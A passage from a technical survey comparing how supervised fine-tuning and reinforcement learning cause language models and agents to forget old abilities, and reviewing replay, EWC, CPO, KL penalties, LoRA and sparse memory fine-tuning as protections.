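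Forgetting followed the same curve for networks trained by SFT and by RL when plotted against KL(base‖new), the divergence between the original and retrained models on the new task's inputs. A quadratic curve fit the data with R² = 0.96. KL in the opposite direction did almost as well, at 0.93, but measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. One of the best of these counted movement more heavily in weights that mattered for the old task. The curvature calculation suggests that such a measure should work well, but it still did much worse than KL.

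The same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. A developer could use this relationship without choosing which old abilities to test, because using it requires only prompts from the new task.

A correlation doesn't show that the distance causes the forgetting, so the researchers changed the distance directly. For each digit picture, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the original network's answers, then used SFT on labels drawn from that mix. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. The forgetting therefore depends on which correct answers the network imitates, not on imitation itself. The researchers could calculate the closest mix because there were only ten labels. The same calculation isn't possible for replies to a customer, because nobody can list every correct one.

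### Three ways to be right

Suppose a parcel is lost, and a replacement and a refund are both correct responses. The base model offers a replacement with probability 0.3 and a refund with probability 0.1. The rest of the time it wrongly tells the customer to keep waiting.

In 1,000 attempts, the model will produce about 300 replacements, 100 refunds and 600 wrong answers. If training reinforces only the 400 correct attempts, in the proportions in which they occur, the new model will offer a replacement 75% of the time and a refund 25% of the time. Its distance from the base model is

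KL(new‖base) = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.1) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose the retailer's staff always give refunds and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The result is 1 × log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

| Model | Replacement | Refund | Keep waiting | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct answers reweighted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Replacements only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
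| Refunds only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

All three new models always answer correctly. None could have a KL below 0.92, because the base model gave the two correct answers a combined probability of only 40%, and log(1/0.4) is 0.92. Any KL above that comes from changing the relative probabilities of the two correct answers, which the task didn't require.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with rewards of 0 and 1 leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL(new‖base). They call this preference RL's Razor. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers closely, and that the model's possible distributions have a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack. A real run may not keep the ratio of three to one. Replacements appear in more rollouts, so they get more reinforcement, and their share can grow beyond 75%. Even if their share reached 100%, the KL would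 be 1.20, well below the KL for refunds only.

The proof uses KL(new‖base), but the forgetting curve uses KL(base‖new). In this example KL(base‖new) is infinite for all three new models, because each gives zero probability to an answer the base model sometimes gave. Real models give every answer at least a little probability. If the new model keeps 1% on each answer that its training discourages, KL(base‖new) is 2.09 after reweighting and 3.25 after imitating refunds. For any fixed share of wrong answers, both directions of KL are smallest when the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to each other.

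None of this explains why a large change in replies to parcel complaints should make a model worse at handling warranty claims, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism. But they found that the training steps with the largest KL changes on digits tended to move the weights in directions that raised the loss on clothing.

### On-policy answers or failed attempts

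RL might forget less because it trains on the model's own answers, or because it also learns from failed attempts. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chemistry model with four methods.

| Method | Source of the answers | Use of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Makes them less likely |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | Ignores them |
| SFT | Another model | Has none |
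| SimPO | Other models | Makes them less likely |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated as the model changes. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the method trained on incorrect ones.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives the changes for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the other abilities improved.

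| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

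Both models learned more about following instructions from SFT than from GRPO, which may explain some of the extra forgetting in those two rows. It can't explain the arithmetic rows, where models trained with GRPO learned far more and showed no measurable forgetting.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the results stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL method that uses the raw reward in place of an advantage. It learned less than GRPO but usually forgot about as little. The most it forgot was 7.7 points, with Llama 8B trained on instructions.

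Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but these results count against their explanation. According to Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to a protective effect of the advantage calculation. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the same explanation as learning from negative examples. The two descriptions overlap because the advantage gives failed attempts their negative weight. However, REINFORCE forgot little without using an advantage, and so did 1–0 REINFORCE, which ignores failed attempts.

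### How fresh the answers must be

Generating new answers after every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also tested schedules that need less. In Self-SFT, the starting model answers every prompt five times, then trains on its correct answers for two passes. This is ordinary rejection sampling, and it caused a lot of forgetting. After knowledge training with Self-SFT, the 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. Iterative-SFT instead generates a new set of answers at the start of each pass. In tests on two Qwen models, it matched or beat SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting.

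Self-SFT's failure is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. Its examples come from the reweighted distribution in the lost-parcel case, which is the closest distribution to the base model that is always right. Yet Self-SFT moved the small Llama model much further from the base than GRPO did, with a KL(base‖new) of 39.3 compared with 4.1. One likely reason is that a fixed set of at most five answers per prompt is a poor sample of that distribution, and repeated training on it teaches the model to reproduce those particular answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

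Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across the two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. The correlation is low partly because KL values differ greatly between tasks. For the small Qwen model, GRPO on arithmetic produced a KL of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points, while Self-SFT on knowledge produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0. In the circuit experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the RL model also had the larger KL and forgot less. A developer comparing several training runs on one task might use KL as an early warning, but no safe value applies to every task.

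### Several tasks in a row

An agent that retrains regularly will learn one task after another. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles, in that order. For comparison, they also trained on all four tasks mixed together. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Logic |
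|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| SFT, one task at a time | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| RL, one task at a time | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |

Zhu and colleagues summarise this as a 23.1% decline for SFT in stages and a 24.9% gain for RL in stages. Both figures average the relative changes, and about three-quarters of the SFT decline comes from logic. But logic was the last task in the sequence, so no later training could have erased it. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35%, so the earlier stages seem to have left the model unable to learn logic properly, which is different from forgetting it. SFT in stages also lowered scores in a larger model, with 7 billion weights, which ended 11.7 points below its starting average over six tests. With RL in stages, it ended 7.5 points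 above that average.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that RL updates for different tasks get in each other's way less. Think of the gradient from each attempt as the sum of a part that all attempts at the same prompt share and a part that belongs to that attempt alone. In the earlier GRPO example, the four advantages were +1, −1, −1 and +1. They add up to zero, so the shared part cancels and only the differences between attempts affect the weights. SFT has no such cancellation. For tasks i and j, the researchers derive these limits on interference, measured as the average dot product of the two tasks' gradients:

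SFT interference ≤ Mᵢ × Mⱼ

RL interference ≤ Vᵢ × Vⱼ

M is the typical size of the SFT gradient for one example, and V measures how much the gradients differ between attempts at the same prompt. The weight changes fit this account. They averaged 7.4 in size for SFT and 0.03 for RL, and the RL changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles to each other. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each task and added the weight changes together, the combined model kept about 95% of the separate models' performance with RL but only 66% with SFT.

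The experiment somewhat exaggerates the contrast because SFT and RL used different training data and the SFT learning rate was about three times higher. The formulas give only upper limits, so they can't show that SFT gradients must conflict. Zhu and colleagues add that RL leaves most weights nearly unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format that rounds away very small changes. In a more precise format, the same training changed weights throughout the model and performed equally well.

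REINFORCE forgets little without using advantages. This is consistent with the cancellation argument, because when a model samples its own answers, the shared part averages out to zero over many attempts. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes each update less noisy without changing its average direction. The cancellation argument therefore also depends on the data being on-policy.

### Agents that act over many turns

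Most of these experiments test a model on one answer to one prompt. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that take many steps. They used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models in five simulated environments: a web shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

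In 20 experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model trained in one environment and then in another. The second round lowered its score in the first environment by an average of only 2 points. For example, training in TextCraft after WebShop lowered the WebShop score from 86.5 to 86.3. Losses were larger when TextCraft came first. The TextCraft score fell in all four of those experiments, by an average of 5.9 points and by as much as 9.25 points after training in SearchQA. The TextCraft test had only 100 tasks, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain.

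The agent's scores sometimes fell much further in environments it had never trained in. The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored 28.6 in WebShop, and training in BabyAI reduced this to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on that list. In another experiment, an agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI. After further training in WebShop, it scored 49.7, well below the untrained model's 67.0.

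The retailer could run into the same problem. If the simulated customers always state their order number, RL may produce an agent that no longer looks it up. On-policy data doesn't prevent this, because the agent's own successful attempts would all rely on the customer giving the number. Xi and colleagues did not test SFT, so their experiments can't show whether it would have damaged their agents more or less than RL did.

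### A benchmark on which RL forgets

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests made RL look less prone to forgetting than it is. Lai and colleagues, for instance, tested a vision-language model on datasets two to seven years older than the model. The model may have seen similar material in its original training, which would make the tested skills easier to keep. Another study that Luo and colleagues criticise relied on a single jigsaw task.

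Their alternative is MRCL, a sequence of five tasks that combine images and text: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. All five datasets came out between May and October 2025. The researchers chose tasks on which the model initially did poorly and gave low probability to the correct answers.

They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the five tasks in turn. The next table compares average accuracy on each task right after the model learned it with average accuracy after training on all five. GSPO is a newer RL method related to GRPO.

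| Weights | Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| 2 billion | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 2 billion | GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 14.8 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
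| 4 billion | GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| 8 billion | SFT | 62.6% | 42.6% | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% | 9.5 |
| 8 billion | GSPO | 69.4% | 55.6% | 13.8 |

These averages understate the forgetting, because they include the last task, which the model had no time to forget. Over the first four tasks, the 4-billion-weight model lost an average of 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with SFT.

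The same model also lost general ability. Its average score on 11 other image benchmarks fell from 59.5% before training to 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after SFT. But GRPO did worse than SFT on questions about photographs of everyday scenes, where the score fell from 68.2% to 47.6% with GRPO and to 51.2% with SFT. In the 8-billion-weight model, SFT scored almost 20 points higher than GRPO on that test.

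### Drift on the new task and on the old ones

Luo and colleagues put the failure down to measuring KL on the wrong data. GRPO's optional penalty limits KL(new‖old) on prompts from the new task. A penalty on parcel complaints can stay close to zero while the same weight changes alter the agent's replies to warranty claims, since it never looks at those replies. What matters for forgetting is how far the model drifts on the old tasks, and for this they derive a bound:

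change in old-task reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on the old model's answers to old-task prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which is the largest loss possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. An agent whose attempts run to 20,000 tokens would need a D of 0.000001 for the 10-point guarantee. A small enough drift on old tasks is therefore safe, but a large drift may also be harmless, because the model may only have changed the wording of a correct answer.

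The argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL on the new task tended to rise along with forgetting in their experiments. That can be true even if nothing guarantees it. Luo and colleagues also write that *RL's Razor* partly credits the KL penalty for RL's advantage, but its language-model runs had no such penalty, and it attributes the advantage to on-policy sampling.

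In the MRCL results, the penalty cut GRPO's average loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-weight model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smallest one, although Luo and colleagues conclude that it fails to reduce forgetting. The 4-billion-weight model learned almost as much with the penalty and finished 3.7 points higher than without it, while the smallest model learned much less and finished 2 points lower. The penalty therefore limited both learning and forgetting, and whether it helped overall depended on the model. Luo and colleagues used their bound to design a replacement, called CPO, which restricts changes to selected weights.

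### How far the findings conflict

The results are largely consistent in showing that RL forgets less than SFT. On MRCL, GRPO lost about half as much as SFT at every model size. The results vary more on how much RL forgets in absolute terms, from almost nothing to more than 13 points.

The experiments test different abilities for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained on one task and then tested abilities from the model's original training. MRCL mainly tests skills the model had recently learned from 1,400 to 8,000 examples, and such skills may be easier to disrupt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because general abilities declined too.

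The number of tasks probably affects forgetting, but it can't fully explain the differences between studies either. Zhu and colleagues' models learned four tasks in a row by RL and did about as well on each as models trained on that task alone. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, one further round of training reduced the earlier score by about 2 points. On MRCL, the 4-billion-parameter model lost roughly 5 points per earlier task with each later stage of GRPO.

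Task similarity plausibly explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of text reasoning and a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. RL on one task improved the other three by an average of 2.3 points. MRCL's tasks are less familiar and have less in common. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simple simulation with bell curves, where RL began to disturb the old behaviour once the new one was far enough from anything the model already did. However, MRCL also uses vision-language models, and no experiment has separately varied the type of model, the number of tasks and their familiarity.

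The MRCL results are a reason to test the retailer's agent on its old abilities as thoroughly after RL as after SFT. New kinds of parcel complaint probably resemble what the agent already handles, so training on them may cause small losses. Training it to use a new returns system with unfamiliar tools would be riskier.

The choice of method also depends on what the agent can already do. If every attempt fails, GRPO provides no training signal, and the developer may need a few staff demonstrations to start the behaviour. Once the agent succeeds occasionally, the developer can switch to RL, which uses more compute, or train on the agent's own successes, generating a new set for each pass. The developer can also train on demonstrations through self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher and the training data stays on-policy.

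## Protecting old abilities with replay, penalties and restricted updates

On MRCL, models lost old abilities even when they learned from their own attempts. A developer can limit such losses by mixing old material into the training, penalizing harmful changes, or restricting which weights the training can alter. Each method requires stored data, memory or extra computation, or slows learning.

### Replay

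A developer who uses replay first chooses a share p, such as 1%. Whenever the training software picks an example, it takes one from the old data with probability p and one from the new data otherwise. The loss becomes

(1 − p) × loss on the new data + p × loss on the old data

so the gradient now pulls against changes that make the old data less likely.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how large the share needs to be. They trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text. They then trained them further on 12 narrower collections, including emails, legal texts and computer code. The amount of new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay share from zero to 5%, which made 1,500 runs. From each run they took the checkpoint that best predicted unseen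 text of the new kind, and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on web text. The results fit a formula:

rise in loss on web text = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct new tokens and N is the number of weights. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each collection. More new text means longer training and more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. B measures how much a little replay helps. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the first term by 6.44^0.74, or about 4. With 30 million tokens of papers, the formula gives the smallest model a rise of about 0.7 without replay and 0.2 with it. For the largest model, replay reduces the rise from about 0.11 to 0.07.

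The other constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted imply that 1% replay removes between 51% of the first term (for Wikipedia, which resembles the web text) and 96% (for mathematics problems, which don't). Replay can't remove E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every collection. The researchers attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of the original training and undid some of that training's benefit. Their conclusion that 1% replay "prevents" forgetting is therefore slightly too strong, though the protection is large for such a small share.

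It is also much larger than the mixture theory of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggests, probably because that theory does not account for prompts. The first few words of a real passage usually show whether it is an email or a web page, so the model can learn about one without forgetting the other.

A 1% replay share adds about 1% to the number of training tokens, although the best checkpoint came somewhat later as the share grew. Replay could also help with the new task. When the researchers had only 900,000 tokens of emails, a small share of web text made the models less likely to memorise them, but too large a share left too little training on the emails.

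A developer can test replay shares on a small model first, which takes less compute. Formulas fitted to models of up to 334 million weights predicted larger models' loss on web text to within 0.83% on average. A run with the 334-million-weight model took under 30 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with up to seven hours on eight for the largest model. However, 0.83% of a typical loss is about 0.02, a sizeable part of the increase in loss when a large model forgets little.

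### Choosing the old data, or managing without it

These experiments used models trained only to predict text, and measured only how well they predicted web text. The retailer's agent has also learned to call tools, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and web pages contain few examples of any of this. It would be safer to replay some material from each kind of earlier training, plus records of the agent's own older tasks. However, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes harder with every stage of training a model goes through.

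With RL, the developer can mix in prompts from old tasks and have the model attempt them again. This keeps the data on-policy, but each old task needs a working checker and new rollouts, so it costs more than adding stored text. The 1% result may not apply, because nobody in that study trained with rewards. (RL researchers also use "replay" for reusing recent attempts at the current task. That saves rollouts but doesn't protect old tasks.)

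The retailer may have to delete customer conversations after a few months, and a company that builds on another developer's model usually never had the original training data. However, the stock of old data can be small. In one run, Bethune and colleagues had used only about 600,000 tokens of web text when the model reached its best checkpoint. They then limited the stock to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens, using their smallest model and making old text 1% of the training data. Very little old text was enough when the new training was short, but during long training the model saw the same passages repeatedly, began to memorise them, and forgot more of everything else. A varied sample is therefore more useful than a few passages repeated many times.

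If no old examples remain, the old checkpoint can generate new ones. The developer gives it invented warranty claims and replays its answers when training the new model. Anthony Robins proposed this method in 1995 and called it pseudorehearsal. The new model also learns the old one's mistakes, and the developer has to think of every situation in which the old behavior should be preserved. While the old conversations still exist, the developer can instead measure which weights the old task depends on and keep only those measurements.

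### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested on image tasks and Atari games, works this way. After the old task, the software records each weight's value θᵢ* and its importance Fᵢ. Training on the new task then uses

total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the protection. The importance is the weight's Fisher information:

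Fᵢ = average of (slope of log p(y, given x) with respect to θᵢ)²

Here x is a prompt from the old task and y is an answer. A weight has high Fisher importance if a small change to it would greatly change the probabilities of the old answers. Luo and colleagues point out that the original method used answers from a fixed dataset, whereas their derivation for RL uses answers that the old model generates.

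Suppose a tiny model with two weights decides whether to pass a case to a human, and currently does so half the time.

| Change | New chance of calling a human | Fisher importance | Penalty if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight + 0.1 | 73% | 25 | 0.125 |
| Second weight + 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.00125 |

The two changes are the same size, but EWC penalises the first 100 times as heavily. The penalty is also a good estimate of how far the behaviour has moved. For the first change, the penalty is 0.125 and KL(old‖new) is 0.120. With λ = 1, EWC roughly limits KL(old‖new) over the old task's prompts, which is the quantity in Luo and colleagues' forgetting bound.

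The approximation is good only for small changes, and it can fail badly for behaviour to which the model gives a very high probability. If the tiny model called a human 99.9% of the time, the first weight's importance would be only 0.1, because a small change would hardly affect such a high probability. Lowering the weight by 1 would then add a penalty of only 0.05, but the chance of calling a human would fall to about 4%, and KL(old‖new) would be 3.1. The rules an agent follows most reliably, such as never revealing another customer's address, may therefore get less protection than behaviour it shows less consistently. A developer who uses EWC still needs regression tests for those rules.

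EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, which takes about 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes per number. It also needs an extra round of gradient calculations over the old data. Luo and colleagues argue that both requirements make EWC awkward to use when training is spread over many machines. EWC keeps storage and computation manageable by treating each weight separately, so it ignores how changes to two weights can combine.

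Applying the penalty to a LoRA adapter takes less storage, because the adapter has far fewer weights than the full model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes one such method, LaLoRA, which reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less, or more slowly. LaLoRA estimated the importance of weights from substitute datasets, and a broader set of substitutes gave better protection, so the method may help developers who don't have the original training data.

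### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues designed Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) to protect performance on old tasks during RL without old data or Fisher calculations. CPO estimates each weight's importance more simply, from how far the weight moved while the model was learning a task.

1. Train on the first task with GSPO and no penalty.
2. Compare every weight with its value before the task.
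3. In each weight matrix, mark the weights that moved most as protected. The researchers marked the top 2.5% in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models and the top 10% in the 2-billion-weight model.
4. Train on the next task with the penalty below.
5. Add the weights that moved most during this task to the protected set, and continue with the next task.

total loss = RL loss + (λ / number of protected weights) × sum over protected weights of |θᵢ − θᵢ before this task|

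The researchers set λ to 100. The argument for using movement starts from the RL gradient, which multiplies an attempt's advantage by the slope of the log probability. Fisher importance is the average square of that same slope, so important weights tend to get larger gradients and move further. In the researchers' derivation,

average (movement)² = η² × σ² × C × F

where η is the learning rate, σ² is the average squared advantage and C is a factor that differs between weights. Ranking weights by movement gives the same order as ranking them by F if C is roughly equal for all of them, and the researchers show that some looser conditions also suffice.

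The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This should weaken the link between movement and importance, so the best support for the method is a direct test on the 4-billion-weight model. Protecting the weights that had moved most gave a final average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% for protecting randomly chosen weights and 55.9% for GSPO with no protection.

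The form of the penalty mattered about as much. When the researchers used squared distances, as EWC does, final accuracy fell to 57.4%. A squared penalty hardly resists small movements, so many protected weights drifted a little and the changes added up. An absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, which kept most protected weights close to where they were. The paper gives results for only one strength of the squared penalty, so a different strength might have narrowed the gap.

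The table compares CPO with GRPO and GSPO after all five MRCL tasks. The loss is how far average accuracy has fallen since the model learned each task.

| Weights | GRPO, final | GSPO, final | CPO, final | GSPO, loss in points | CPO, loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 44.3% | 49.9% | 53.8% | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| 4 billion | 48.5% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 billion | 56.6% | 55.6% | 67.5% | 13.8 | 1.8 |

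GSPO is the fairest comparison because CPO is GSPO with a penalty. Over the first four tasks, the 4-billion-weight model lost an average of 3.0 points with CPO and 17.7 with GSPO. CPO learned each new task about as well as GSPO, so it didn't preserve old abilities simply by learning less. With Dr. GRPO, another variant of GRPO, the same model ended at 44.7%.

CPO helped the smallest model much less, even though it protected four times as large a share of the weights per task. That model's final navigation accuracy was 23.7% with CPO, barely above the 20.6% with GSPO.

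CPO also mostly preserved general abilities. On 11 other image benchmarks, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 59.5% before any of this training, 64.3% after CPO and 50.9% after GSPO. Much of the gain with CPO came from mathematics. On questions about photographs of everyday scenes, the CPO model's score fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, about 10 points below the GSPO model's.

Luo and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, but the software has to store the previous weights and a list of the protected ones. The experiments don't compare CPO with EWC or replay. They cover only one sequence of five tasks, so it's unclear how CPO would perform over dozens of updates. An agent that retrained every week would add up to 2.5% of its weights to the protected set each time. If no weight were selected twice, all of them could be protected after 40 updates, leaving little room to learn. Each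 penalty also measures movement only from the latest checkpoint, so protected weights can still drift a little in every round.

The protected set also starts empty, so a newly released agent's first update is unrestricted and can damage whatever the agent learned before release. A developer with a checkpoint from before the last stage of the original training could fill the set by comparing that checkpoint with the released model, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

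### KL penalties on skills the model still needs

EWC and CPO penalise changes to the model's weights. A KL penalty instead penalises changes to its outputs. GRPO usually applies this penalty only to prompts from the task being trained, but a developer can also apply it to prompts that use a skill the training might damage.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this made a difference. In this method, a single language model chooses an action, predicts what will happen next, criticises the action and writes a better one. Training teaches the model to predict accurately and to choose the better action straight away. Hong, Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, the guessing game 20 Questions and simulated customer service, using models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

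The model follows prompts to write its revised actions and the combined forecasts that serve as training targets, but the method doesn't train it to do either. As training went on, the model became worse at following these prompts, so it produced worse material to learn from. In every run, the score eventually fell to zero. This is within-task collapse, a fall in performance on the task being trained, and it happened because the model forgot skills that the training relied on.

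The researchers added two penalties of the form KL(current model‖initial model), one on the combined forecasts and one on the revised actions. These prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but that did little to improve the final score, so the researchers left the penalties out and stopped each run before the damage became noticeable. The 32-billion-weight model trained this way completed 56% of the retail customer-service tasks, compared with 49% for GRPO. The paper gives no scores for the runs with penalties.

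For a single round of training, stopping early is simpler than using a penalty and avoids running a second model. It is less useful to an agent that retrains repeatedly, because each round can add to the damage from the last. Penalties may not be enough for such an agent either, and they have failed in some experiments with repeated self-training.

### LoRA

LoRA mainly saves compute, but it also limits how much a model can change. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested how much this limit protects old abilities in the 2023 model Llama-2-7B. They trained it on code or mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science.

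After SFT on programming questions, the model averaged 41.4% on the old tests with full training and 50.9% with an adapter of rank 64. The adapter also learned less, scoring 41.7% on HumanEval, the programming test, after four passes through the data, compared with a best score of 49.7% for full training. An adapter of rank 256 scored 49.8% and still forgot less than full training.

Other kinds of training gave different results. When the model read 20 billion tokens of raw code, even the rank-256 adapter learned less than full training (22.4% against 26.3% on HumanEval), but it kept more of the model's old abilities (61.7% against 54.5%). Full training had already reached about the adapter's HumanEval score after 4 billion tokens. When trained on mathematics questions, the rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full training, which offered a slightly better balance between learning and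 forgetting. The choice of rank therefore trades learning against forgetting, and the best rank depends on the task.

Later work shows that even a low rank doesn't guarantee protection. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well. LoRA usually forgot less, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. But with some choices of learning rate and adapter scaling, it forgot more than full training while reaching nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

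To find out why, they broke each weight matrix down into directions, each with its own strength. Full training slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, almost at right angles to all the old ones. When they weakened these after training, the models became much better at predicting their original kind of text and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Palit and colleagues similarly recovered lost facts by removing the strongest direction of change from each update. In both cases, much of the forgetting came from a few directions that a developer can find and shrink without retraining.

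Intruder dimensions build up when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA models in that setting tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned models. A developer who merges a new adapter into the weights every week could therefore lose the protection against forgetting that LoRA offers in a single round of training.

The alternative is to keep a separate adapter for each task and switch between them. Training the parcel adapter then can't affect how the model handles warranty claims, as long as the program sends each request to the right adapter. A message about both a late parcel and a broken product would be harder to handle, and training one adapter doesn't improve the others.

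Both studies used models that are now several years old, and neither trained with RL, which forgets less than SFT to begin with.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues restrict updates much more tightly. Their method needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots that replaces one of the ordinary layers. For each token, the layer looks up a few slots and combines their contents. In their 1.3-billion-weight model, the table had a million slots, and the layer made 128 lookups per token.

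Updating every slot that the new text uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. The software therefore scores each slot with a formula from document search:

score = share of this batch's lookups × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of general web text. Suppose one slot receives 5% of the lookups in the new batch and appears in 900 background batches, which gives it a score of 0.005. Another slot receives 2% of the lookups but appears in only nine background batches, so it scores 0.092. The software updates the second slot first because it rarely appears in the background text, even though it receives fewer lookups in the new batch. For single facts, the researchers updated the top 500 slots at each step and left the rest of the model unchanged.

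In the first experiment, the model was trained on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, each in many different wordings. Forgetting was measured by the drop in F1, a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge. For the same amount of new learning, F1 fell by 89% with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. In a second experiment, the model was trained on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, and sparse updates again caused much less forgetting than the other methods while reaching the same accuracy on the new questions.

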